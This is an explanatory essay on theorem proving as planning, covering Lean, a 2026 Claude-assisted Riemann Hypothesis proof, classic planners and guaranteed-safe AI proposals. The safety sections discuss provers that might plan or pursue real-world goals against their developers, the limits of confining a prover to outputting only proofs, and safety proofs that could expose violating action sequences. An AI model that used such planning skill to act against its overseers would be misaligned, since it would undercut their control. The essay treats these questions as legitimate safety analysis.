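# Theorem proving as planning, and whether the skill carries over to real-world goals

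## Formal proof, planning and the question of what a prover can do

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find mathematical proofs. Many current systems work with a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof that people or machines have written in a formal language. The best known today is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013. Without such a tool, a proof's reliability depends on the people who have read it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a proof seems complete, a tiny error turns up, and the author rebuilds the argument only to find another error.

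A program that finds long proofs has to choose intermediate statements to aim at, divide its computing time among them and give up on approaches that aren't working. Someone organizing an expedition or a company merger does something similar. If the similarity is deep, a machine that is very good at proofs also has a skill that could serve a real-world goal, meaning an aim about how things are outside the proof assistant. If it is superficial, such a machine is closer to a very good chess program. The answer matters a lot for some AI safety proposals, which depend on strong provers.

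### Proof states, tactics and the kernel

To prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd, a user first enters the statement. Lean then displays a proof state, which lists the open goals (statements that still lack a proof) and the assumptions available for each. At first, the only open goal is the theorem itself. The user then types tactics, which are commands that turn one proof state into another. One tactic introduces a number n and the assumption that n is odd, which leaves the open goal that n² is odd. Another unpacks the definition of "odd" and yields a whole number k with n = 2k + 1.

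The user now has to think of a number m for which n² = 2m + 1, and m = 2k² + 2k works. With that choice the open goal becomes (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, and a tactic for routine algebra closes it. With m = 2k² instead, the equation would fail for every k except zero, and no tactic could close the goal. The user would then have to backtrack, which means returning to the point before the choice and picking again. In his slides, de Moura (2025) calls theorem proving in Lean "an interactive game" and shows its "game board".

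Tactics can be as elaborate and unreliable as their authors like, because they don't decide whether a proof is valid. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean has two layers. The elaborator, which is large and extensible, translates what the user typed into a minimal logical language. The kernel, which is small, only checks that translation step by step. Kernels have had bugs, so programmers have written versions in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. A user can export a finished proof and check it with every version.

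A prover is an AI system that searches for proofs a proof assistant will accept. Many provers are, or are built around, language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model either outputs a tactic for a given proof state or writes a whole proof at once. The kernel rejects anything invalid, so a prover can be wrong thousands of times and lose only computing time. Progress has been quick. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites an OpenAI system that proved 56.5% of theorems in the Metamath proof system in 2020 and a Meta system that proved 82.6% two years later, though people had already proved all of these theorems.

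### The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He released a short note and a Lean library of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, but no conventional paper.

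A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in English. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.) The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and went through four tests that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published the week before:

1. *Is the formal statement the right one?* It came from Mathlib, and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on it well before there was a proof.
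2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement and not some neighbor of it?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. *Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?* Several checkers accepted the export. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

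The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled, that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separately written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations they depend on.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof passed Lean's check, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still argue over whether it answers the question originally posed.

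The corrections to the Riemann announcement, made within days, concerned its presentation. Alpöge's note had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages; on 23 November he said this was a joke and apologized. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him on the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau and others, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it. At the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported no documented fundamental error.

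Human understanding lags well behind. Rubinstein's draft explanation reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Fields medalist James Maynard as noting that no human yet fully understands the proof. So mathematicians have very good grounds to believe the theorem but, for now, a poor grasp of why it holds. The safety proposals below would deliberately put people in that position.

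### Why safety proposals want strong provers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release. The paper proposes a quantitative guarantee in place of a record of passed tests. The guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

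In the simplest case, the verifier outputs a proof that the system never violates the specification. Often that is unrealistic, and the claim instead takes the form "in world model M, the probability that system A violates specification S is at most ε". If that can't be proved either, the definition allows an estimate that converges on a true bound as computing time grows. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to include too many effects rather than too few where it cannot be exact.

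Tegmark and Omohundro propose *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a formal proof of its own compliance, and hardware that runs only such software. They break the work into four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification and AI to do the coding and proving, which take enormous work by hand. Their example is seL4, a small operating-system core that people verified with what they call "gargantuan effort". Nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof is hard to find but easy to check, and no prover can prove a false theorem, however clever or malicious it is.

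Suppose that nobody can build a strong enough prover without also building a capable general planner. A developer who follows this plan must then build and run, before any guarantee exists, the kind of system that the guarantee was meant to cover. The checker examines only the proof, so it does not constrain what else the prover does while it is running. Dalrymple and colleagues trace humanity's power over other species to its capacity "to devise and carry out complex plans for reshaping our environment", so by their own account planning skill is not a harmless by-product.

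If proving ability is instead separate from general planning ability, a developer could train a superhuman prover that is no more able to pursue real-world goals than a chess program is, and it would supply the proposal's proofs at little risk. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a safeguard that would work in either case, at least in principle. They argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so the prover should be allowed to output only proofs. How much effort that confinement deserves still depends on what the prover could do if the confinement failed.

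### The argument and the reply

Planning here means choosing a sequence of actions by their expected results. Proof search fits this definition closely enough to be written as a formal planning problem, with tactics as actions and proof states as results. The argument that this skill extends beyond mathematics has two premises.

- **A1.** Hard proofs need long-horizon planning: the prover must make choices whose value shows only many steps later.
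- **A2.** Planning skill is not tied to the domain in which a system acquired it.
- **A3.** So a strong prover has skill that is usable for real-world goals.

The reply runs as follows.

- **R1.** A proof assistant supplies exact rules and a closed set of moves. The prover can learn precisely what any tactic does by running it.
- **R2.** The world supplies neither. Nobody has a complete list of the actions open to a planner there, or exact rules for what follows from them.
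- **R3.** So skill at planning inside a proof assistant need not be usable outside it.

The set of moves is closed because the rules of the language determine in advance which moves are legal. A closed set can still be infinite. In the odd-number example, a user may propose any of infinitely many values of m. A task whose states, moves and winning condition all follow from formal rules is a fixed formal game.

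The reply can grant A1, and the events of 2026 favor granting it, though less clearly than the headlines suggest. Alpöge gives an example of what Claude contributed. An older argument by Stepanov settles a version of the problem in which other objects replace the whole numbers. It relies on multiplicity, which roughly means using functions that vanish to high order at chosen points. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so the new proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into one with another. For a weighted sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. That decision concerns the structure of the whole proof, and its value shows only much later.

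Alpöge also writes that he set the direction, combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem and guiding the work to the right setting before Claude outpaced him. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse." It is hard to establish how the planning was divided between them, because the main account comes from one participant, an employee of the company that makes Claude, and he warns that he is paraphrasing a machine summary for the parts he knows least. The kernel's result can't settle the question, since it would be the same whoever had done the planning.

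Another project from 2026 had much less human steering. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an internal Anthropic model turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days of largely unsupervised work. It proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used about 29,500 of them, which looks like good planning. But Andrew Wiles had published the 129-page proof in 1995, Anthropic had made several failed attempts before this one, and the successful run relied on an outside tool that helps AI agents pick their next step. The Riemann proof did take a new approach, but with a human guide. Together the two projects make A1 plausible, though neither shows a prover planning something new over a long stretch by itself.

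The two sides disagree mainly about A2. Some of what a prover learns seems transferable, such as breaking a problem into pieces or noticing that a line of attack has stalled. Other knowledge is specific to proving, and knowing which Mathlib lemma closes a certain kind of open goal will not help anyone run a port. Which kind makes up most of a prover's strength is an empirical question. Claude is a poor test case because it is a general-purpose model, trained on text about nearly everything, and would have some ability to plan outside mathematics even if it had never seen any Lean. The fact that one system is good at both tasks does not show that learning to prove theorems produced the planning ability. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after training on mathematics.

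The reply also has a weakness, because it is about a prover working on pure mathematics, where nothing in the problem refers to the world. In guaranteed-safe AI, provers would work on theorems about a world model, a formal description of real surroundings and of what actions do to them. R2 still holds, because the description may be wrong or incomplete. But the prover would be working out the consequences of actions in an approximation of the real world, which is much closer to real-world planning than number theory is.

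### Method, skill and pursuit

"Carry over" can mean three different things, and people on both sides tend to slide between them.

Saying that the skill carries over can mean that the search method does. This method is an algorithm that proposes moves, examines where they lead and spends more effort on the promising ones. An engineer can take it from a prover and use it on another problem, given a way to generate moves and predict their effects. Success would show only that the algorithm carries over, because the network that proposed tactics in Lean may be useless on the new problem, and the engineer may have had to train another from scratch.

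It can also mean that the skill the network learned in training carries over. The test is then transfer, a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. A prover with no explicit search could show a lot of transfer, if training on proofs had made the model better at thinking through a delivery schedule. A prover could also show no transfer even if the search algorithm around it succeeded in many other fields.

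A system pursues a real-world goal if it selects its actions because they bring about some state of affairs outside the proof assistant. A system can be skilled at planning without doing this. For example, a model may be able to write an excellent plan for acquiring money when someone asks for one, but otherwise do nothing to acquire it. Persistent search for a proof is also weak evidence that a system pursues real-world goals, since the search is directed at a list of open goals in Lean.

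The success of tree search in robotics is no evidence that theorem provers can plan in the real world. Even if training on mathematics measurably improves a prover's planning, that doesn't suggest it will pursue real-world goals. A prover could act against its developers only if it could plan in the real world and also pursued goals there. Misuse requires only planning skill that transfers, because the person using the prover can supply the goal.

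## How proving a theorem can be written as a planning problem

A planning problem consists of states, the actions available in each state, the result of each action and a condition that ends the task. An interactive proof in Lean has all of these. *Don't Eliminate Cut* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) describes it as a finite-horizon deterministic Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task made up of successive choices, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. "Deterministic" means that the same tactic, applied to the same proof state, always gives the same result. "Finite-horizon" means that the prover has a fixed number of steps.

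| Planning problem | Lean | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| State | Proof state, with every open goal and its assumptions | x |
| Action | Tactic, with its arguments | a |
| Result of the action | Next proof state | F(x, a) |
| End condition | No open goals | G |
| Rule for choosing actions | The prover's policy | π |
| Step limit | Number of tactics allowed | T |

The process begins at x₀, where the only open goal is the theorem. At step t the policy picks the tactic aₜ with probability π(aₜ | xₜ), and Lean returns xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, aₜ). An invalid tactic leads to a special failure state. G is the set of states with no open goals, and the objective is to maximize

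V(T, x₀) = the probability that xₜ is in G for some t ≤ T.

Because F is deterministic, the policy is the only source of randomness in V. The average of V over a collection of theorems is the prover's expected success rate on that collection.

Sonoda and colleagues attribute F to Lean's kernel, but in Lean the tactic's own program produces the new proof state. A faulty tactic can therefore leave no open goals and still produce a proof that the kernel rejects, so success has to require both an empty goal list and a proof that the kernel accepts.

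A companion paper by Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, defines V*(b, x), the best success probability that any policy could achieve from state x with b steps left. If x has no open goals, V* is 1. If it has some and no steps remain, V* is 0. Otherwise x is worth as much as the best state that a single tactic can reach:

V*(b + 1, x) = the maximum over a of V*(b, F(x, a)).

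If F is deterministic, V* is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when a proof of at most b steps exists. A prover with access to V* would never have to backtrack, since it could always pick a tactic that keeps the value at 1. But Sonoda and colleagues point out that knowing an optimal policy exists doesn't help anyone construct it. Real provers have to guess which states are promising, and much of their skill is in guessing well.

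Provers that write a whole proof at once fit the same description with T = 1. The only state before the end is the theorem, and the only action is the full proof. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional fine-tuning of language models in this one-step form, with one prompt, one response and one score. Any planning by such a prover happens while the model writes the proof, so the decision process does not represent it.

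### A four-step proof

For any two statements p and q, the theorem "if p and q, then q and p" is written p ∧ q → q ∧ p in Lean. Lean displays each open goal after a list of its assumptions, with the symbol ⊢ in front of the goal.

| Tactic | Proof state afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p |
| `constructor` | h : p ∧ q ⊢ q; and h : p ∧ q ⊢ p |
| `exact h.right` | h : p ∧ q ⊢ p |
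| `exact h.left` | no open goals |

The first tactic assumes "p and q" and names the assumption h. The second splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p. The last two prove q from the right part of h and p from the left part.

A legal tactic can lead to a dead end, as the wrong value of m did in the odd-number example. After `intro h`, the user could type `exfalso`, which replaces the open goal with "False". The tactic is sound because anything follows from a contradiction, but the assumption h contains no contradiction, so the new goal cannot be proved.

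The script fails with T = 3 and succeeds with T = 4. But Mathlib's `tauto` tactic, which handles routine logic of this kind, proves the theorem in one step. The number of steps in a proof is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead a prover had to plan, unless you also know which tactics it had available.

The `constructor` tactic turned one open goal into two, and the prover had to close both. Sonoda and colleagues describe the resulting search as an AND/OR structure. The choice of tactic is an OR, because one tactic that works is enough. The open goals that a tactic creates form an AND group, because the prover must close all of them. An open goal is therefore solvable if some tactic either closes it or replaces it with open goals that are all solvable.

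Splitting a goal is risky because the prover must close every goal in an AND group. If a tactic creates five open goals and the prover can close each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of closing all five. A prover may do better with a tactic that leaves a single, harder goal. When several branches need the same lemma, the prover can also save work by proving it once and citing it in each branch.

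### Plans read off proofs

AI research connected proofs with plans early. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described a program, usually called the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Stanford's archive lists it as the first AI program to solve problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon meant for many kinds of problems.

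The General Problem Solver used *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current state with the desired one, picked an action that would reduce the difference, and, if the action didn't yet apply, made its precondition a subgoal. A teaching summary, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reproduces the end of a run on a logic problem, where the program has reached "(P or Q) and R" and needs to reach "(Q or P) and R". The program locates the difference in the left part, finds a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", checks that the rule fits, and applies it. One could use the same procedure to plan a journey.

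Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, went in the opposite direction and used a theorem prover, QA3, to produce plans. He worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had a robot that could push objects. In his simplest example, an object is at point b and the robot should get it to point d. Let s₁ be the initial situation, and let push(b, c, s) be the situation that results when the robot, in situation s, pushes the object from b to c. QA3 receives one fact and two rules:

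- The object is at b in s₁.
- For every situation s, if the object is at b in s, then it is at c in push(b, c, s).
- For every situation s, if the object is at c in s, then it is at d in push(c, d, s).

The theorem to prove is that there exists a situation s in which the object is at d. QA3 assumes that there is no such situation and looks for a contradiction. Along the way it keeps a record, which Green calls the answer literal, of what s has turned out to be:

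1. By the second rule, the object is at d in s if s = push(c, d, s′) and the object is at c in s′. The record becomes push(c, d, s′).
2. By the first rule, the object is at c in s′ if s′ = push(b, c, s″) and the object is at b in s″. The record becomes push(c, d, push(b, c, s″)).
3. The object is at b in s₁, so s″ can be s₁. This contradicts the assumption, and the final record is push(c, d, push(b, c, s₁)).

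Reading from the inside out gives the plan, which is to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. QA3 found the last action first, although Green notes that a different proof strategy could change the order. The proof guarantees that the plan works if the fact and the rules are true. If someone has put a wall between c and d, the proof is still valid, but the plan fails because the robot hits the wall.

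Many actions also have preconditions. Brachman and Levesque (2005) use the example of a robot moving an object from a table to the floor. The robot can always pick the object up, but can drop it only while holding it. The theorem is then that some situation exists in which the object is on the floor *and* which the robot can reach by a legal sequence of actions. Without the second condition, a prover could propose dropping an object that the robot had never picked up.

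AND groups also have a counterpart in Green's method. In another of his examples, action i takes a machine from a to either b or c, but it isn't known in advance which. Action j leads from b to the target, and action k leads there from c. The proof splits into two cases and has to succeed in both. At first QA3 answered only that either "i, then j" or "i, then k" would work, which didn't tell the machine which sequence to follow. With additional axioms for testing a condition, it produced a conditional plan to do i, then j if the machine is at b and k otherwise.

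Green's approach had serious practical problems. When a robot drives across a room, the boxes in the room normally stay where they are, but a rule about the robot's position doesn't imply this. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, explain that Green's system needed extra axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged. After each move in a plan, the prover might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. Researchers call this the *frame problem*. Nilsson and Fikes also objected that the system mixed the search for a good sequence of actions with the search for logical consequences within a single situation.

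Their own planner, STRIPS, separated theorem proving from the search through situations. It described each situation by a list of logical statements and used QA3 only to answer questions about one situation at a time, such as whether an action's precondition held. It searched from one situation to the next using means-ends analysis, borrowed from GPS. Each action had a list of statements to delete and a list to add, and all other statements stayed the same. For a robot driving from a to y, STRIPS would delete "the robot is at a", add "the robot is at y" and keep the statements about the boxes unchanged.

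Kautz and Selman (1996) wrote that by the 1990s many AI researchers believed general theorem-proving techniques were no good for planning. They thought Green's successors were wrong to conclude this, and that the trouble lay in first-order logic, with its rules about "every situation s". They fixed the length of the plan in advance and wrote a separate true-or-false statement, such as "block A is on block B at time 3", for each fact and each action at each time. A solver then looked for a combination of true and false values that satisfied all the constraints. The actions marked true made up the plan.

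In this version, the plan is an assignment that satisfies the constraints, and a proof is needed only to show that no plan of a given length exists. On one problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, the specialized planner Graphplan took more than seven hours. Walksat, a solver that makes random local changes to an assignment, took 22 seconds on Kautz and Selman's encoding. In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, Kautz recalls that within a few years many researchers had dismissed the approach's success as a fluke, before a competition win surprised them.

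### How proofs differ from ordinary plans

Alan Bundy's group at the University of Edinburgh built CLAM, a planner specifically for proofs. Bundy's *Proof Planning* describes how CLAM assembles a plan for a proof before another program carries it out. For each tactic, CLAM has a *method*, a description of when the tactic applies and what it achieves. CLAM chains tactics so that the effects of earlier ones satisfy the preconditions of later ones, much as in a STRIPS plan. It also has *critics*, which detect common ways for a method to fail and suggest repairs.

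Bundy reports that the space of plans was typically many orders of magnitude smaller than the space of proofs, and that CLAM rarely had to backtrack. But CLAM could miss theorems whose proofs didn't follow a familiar pattern. The group tested CLAM mainly on proofs by induction, and its successes included a proof that the design of a complete microprocessor met its specification.

He argues that rule applications can serve as actions, formulas as objects, and successive formulas as successive moments, so he dismisses the most obvious differences from ordinary planning, which are that a proof involves no robot, physical objects or passing of time. He considers some less obvious differences real. For example, objects in a proof needn't persist. When a rule rewrites 0 × X as 0, X disappears, whereas a box still exists after a robot has pushed it.

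The most important item on his list is the absence of goal interaction. Tate (1975), in *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver*, studied problems in which plans for separate goals interfere when carried out one after another, such as swapping the values of two computer registers. Suppose register A holds 3 and B holds 5. Copying B into A achieves the first goal but destroys the 3 that B was supposed to receive. The planner has to anticipate this and save the 3 somewhere else first. The goals in the four-step proof cannot interfere in this way, because closing the open goal q has no effect on the open goal p.

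These goals are not always independent. Lean lets a user postpone a choice, which can leave two open goals sharing an unknown. To prove that some whole number is greater than 5 and less than 7, a user may leave the number blank and face the open goals "? > 5" and "? < 7". Filling the blank with 9 makes the first true and the second false. Bundy mentions a milder case, in which the need for an earlier case split becomes apparent only late in a CLAM proof, and CLAM has to restart from where the split should have been. A prover can avoid much of this interaction between goals by choosing the number first, but someone planning a building project can't stop the plumbers and electricians from needing the same wall.

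Bundy lists several further differences:

- CLAM needed only about a dozen tactics, and they were far more general than the composite actions of an ordinary planner. Its main one, *rippling*, rewrites a formula until a known assumption appears inside it, and it also worked for sums of series and theorems about limits.
- The preconditions of CLAM's tactics concern the written form of a formula. An ordinary planner's preconditions concern the objects themselves, such as whether a box is within reach.
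- CLAM attached markings to parts of a formula to show which parts should move and which should stay.
- A proof planner knows exactly which axioms it has and what it must prove, and nobody is working against it. An ordinary planner may have incomplete information, partners and opponents.

He thinks the problems of missing information and opponents can be overcome, since his group adapted proof planning to the card game bridge, where the players can't see one another's hands. But bridge has fixed rules, so it is still fairly close to mathematics.

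The structure of the task also gives a prover three advantages. First, its moves are deterministic, apart from any randomized outside tools it calls. Second, it can return to any earlier proof state, because a computer can save and reload proof states. SRI's robot had a bumper but no arm, so it could not pull a box back out of a corner. Third, a lemma stays proved, so a prover can cite it later without checking whether anything has changed. The frame problem therefore never arises for finished lemmas, whereas someone may move a box after the robot has pushed it into place.

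Ordinary planners also have some of these advantages while they are only planning. STRIPS could simulate a push and, if the result was no use, return to an earlier description of the room. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish applying an operator, which only changes the description, from executing the corresponding routine, which moves the robot. A Lean prover has no execution stage, because the job is done once the kernel accepts the proof. A robot's plan is a prediction, and the unknown effects and hidden facts that make real-world planning hard may show up only when the robot moves.

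### What the shared form establishes

Proof search is literally planning, and the search method can carry over to other problems. The General Problem Solver (GPS) applied means-ends analysis to logic expressions, and little more than a decade later a robot planner used the same method.

But so many kinds of problems can be written as planning problems that we learn little about who can solve a problem by writing it this way. Kautz and Selman note that finding a STRIPS plan whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem is NP-complete. It can therefore be translated efficiently to and from thousands of other problems, including many puzzles and timetabling tasks. If translation were enough to transfer skill, a program that was good at one of these problems would be good at all of them.

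In practice, the same problem can be much easier or harder to solve depending on how it is encoded and which solver is used. Green reports that several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, and that QA3 found no solution with many of their versions. With a good set of 13 axioms, it solved the three-disc puzzle easily, keeping only 25 of the 98 statements it generated, but choosing those axioms was already part of solving the problem. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, counts this sensitivity to the encoding among the main disadvantages of Green's approach. On Kautz and Selman's blocks problem, a systematic solver called tableau proved that Walksat's plan was as short as possible but could not find the plan itself.

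The decision process also shows what a trained prover has learned, which is a policy π that assigns probabilities to tactics in proof states. For a purpose-built prover, π isn't even defined for a robot in a room. A language model will accept a description of the room, but a high V on theorems doesn't guarantee any level of success there. Proof search is intractable in the worst case, and Sonoda and colleagues hypothesize that provers succeed anyway because the theorems people care about are a highly structured and repetitive subset of all theorems, and a learned policy exploits the repetition. If that is right, a prover could fail on sufficiently unusual theorems in Lean, let alone on shipping schedules. The mapping doesn't support the second premise of the argument for provers as planners, that planning skill isn't tied to the domain in which a system acquired it.

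Green's method shows that a prover can be useful for a real-world goal even if its skill doesn't carry over to such goals. Someone else writes axioms about the real surroundings and asks for a proof that a desirable situation is reachable. The prover only has to prove that theorem, and doesn't need to understand rooms or robots. The reply's point that nobody has exact rules for the world still applies, but it now limits the person who writes the axioms, and rough axioms may be good enough for many purposes.

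This complicates Tegmark and Omohundro's suggested safeguard of letting a prover output only proofs. The restriction would keep the prover from carrying out a plan, but a person can still read the plan from a proof like Green's and follow it. This hardly matters for number theory, but the theorems of guaranteed-safe AI are about what actions do in the world. Even a failed attempt to prove that no sequence of actions violates a safety specification can reveal a sequence that does.

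## How provers set subgoals

The prover chose the `constructor` tactic, and the tactic computed the two open goals, q and p, from the form of the old goal, "q and p". The prover didn't have to produce either new goal itself. These are backward subgoals, because the prover gets them by working back from the statement it has to prove.

A forward subgoal is a statement the prover comes up with. In Lean, a user adds one with the tactic `have`, followed by any statement. Lean then displays two open goals: the new statement, and the original goal with the new statement added to its assumptions. If the user states and proves it outside the main proof, it is a lemma, but it serves the same purpose.

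The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction depends on a forward subgoal. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 2b², and the open goal is "False", because the proof needs a contradiction. Backward tactics can do little with "False" because it has no parts. The proof can proceed once someone writes `have : Even a`. This is true because a² is even, and the square of an odd number is odd. So a = 2k for some k, which gives b² = 2k². Then b is also even, so a and b have the common factor 2, which contradicts the assumption.

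The prover can't tell from the goal "False" that it should aim for "a is even". That statement is worth proving because of what it makes possible several steps later, so inventing a lemma is the part of proving that is most like planning. It is also the part with the most freedom, since Lean accepts any statement after `have`, even if it is false or useless. Backward steps can also require invention. In the odd-number example, someone had to think of m = 2k² + 2k, but the goal showed what kind of thing was missing.

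### How much search a lemma can save

Suppose a proof takes 12 steps, the prover has 10 tactics to choose from at each step, and only one of the 10¹² possible sequences works. If someone supplies three correct, evenly spaced intermediate statements, the prover has four separate three-step searches of 1,000 sequences each, or 4,000 sequences in total. At a thousand sequences per second, the full search takes four seconds instead of about 32 years.

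Correct statements are hard to find, but a prover can gain a lot from a planner that is usually wrong. If only one in 20 proposed decompositions works, and the prover exhausts each before trying the next, it still searches only about 80,000 sequences. Assuming that generating proposals takes no computation, direct search takes less computation only when fewer than one in 250 million proposals work.

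The spacing of the statements matters a lot. If all three come within the first three steps, the prover still has to search the remaining nine steps in one go, with a billion possible sequences. *Planning to Hammer* (2026), which presents a system called Quarry for the proof assistant Rocq, similarly argues that a decomposition is only as easy as its hardest sublemma.

These figures exaggerate the benefit for a trained prover, whose policy doesn't treat all ten tactics as equally likely. If the policy ranks the right tactic first 90% of the time, it has about a 28% chance of finishing a 12-step proof without a mistake, so lemmas add little. For a 100-step proof, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. Splitting a proof into lemmas helps most when the proof is long or the policy guesses poorly.

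### Lemmas that a proof uses more than once

A lemma saves even more work if the proof needs it in several places. Logicians call the rule that permits lemmas the *cut rule*. In many standard systems, a prover can avoid the rule by repeating the lemma's proof wherever the lemma was used, but the resulting proof can be enormously longer.

Sonoda and colleagues give an example in which B follows from A by a chain of seven implications, and the theorem to prove is "(B and B) and (B and B)". The chain appears once in the proof if B is a lemma, and four times if it isn't. Without the lemma, each further doubling of the theorem doubles the number of copies, so after ten doublings in all there are 1,024 copies, or 7,168 steps.

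Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, the retitled May revision of *Don't Eliminate Cut*, turn this into a result about learning. A student model learns by imitating a teacher's successful proofs. A *flat* student sees every lemma's proof copied out in full and has no way to reuse one. A *hierarchical* student predicts which blocks make up a proof, proves each block once and stores the result. The guarantee for the flat student is

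chance of success ≥ 1 − L(η + c·eᵖ).

L is the average number of decisions in one of the teacher's proofs. The student tries only the k moves it ranks highest, and η is the probability that the teacher's move is not among the teacher's k most likely moves. The error e measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, and c and p are constants, with p between 0 and 1. If the bracketed expression is 0.01 and L is 20, the student succeeds at least 80% of the time. If copying raises L to 200, the lower bound becomes negative and so provides no guarantee. Restoring the 80% bound would require reducing the bracketed expression to 0.001, which takes more training proofs.

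The hierarchical student's guarantee counts each shared block once. In an example where every lemma has r uses at the level above and the lemmas are nested D levels deep, the flat student faces about r^D times as many decisions. The number of training proofs that suffices for a given success rate is then exponentially larger in D for the flat student. This conclusion rests on several assumptions:

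- The theorems come from the set that the teacher can prove.
- If every move the teacher would make is on the student's shortlists, the search finds the proof within its budget.
- The teacher usually has a clear preference between the last move on its shortlist and the first one off it, so small errors in the student's predictions rarely push a good move off the list.
- The hierarchical student can work out the lemma structure from finished proofs in which nobody has marked it.
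- Copying out the lemmas really does duplicate hard arguments exponentially often.

The result compares how much data is sufficient for each student. The flat student's amount is larger, but it might need much less than that. The original version said that a flat learner "requires" exponentially more data, and the revision makes only the weaker claim about sufficient amounts. The flat student also treats two copies of the same open goal as unrelated, which is an unusual handicap. Some real provers recognize a repeated proof state and reuse the earlier work without inventing a lemma. The theorem gives a good reason to expect stored lemmas to help with repetitive proofs, but it doesn't provide a method for finding them.

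### From an informal plan to a checked proof

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) introduced the pattern that most later systems follow. A person or a language model writes an informal proof. A language model turns it into a formal sketch, which states the main steps and leaves gaps between them, and an automated prover tries to fill the gaps. One of the paper's examples is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. An informal proof might complete the square, which shows that 28a² − 10a + 1 equals 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28. The sketch would state that identity as a subgoal, and the prover could then finish the proof with routine algebra. Nobody has to check the informal proof, because it only has to help produce a good sketch.

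*Aristotle* (2025) describes a much larger system of this type from the company Harmonic. It processes a theorem as follows:

1. A language model writes an informal proof.
2. It reorganizes the proof into a sequence of lemmas that build on one another, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean reports errors in the translations, and the model corrects them.
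5. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem, using whatever lemmas it has already proved.
6. If the theorem is still open, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved, and the model revises the list. It keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones, which go through translation and search in turn.

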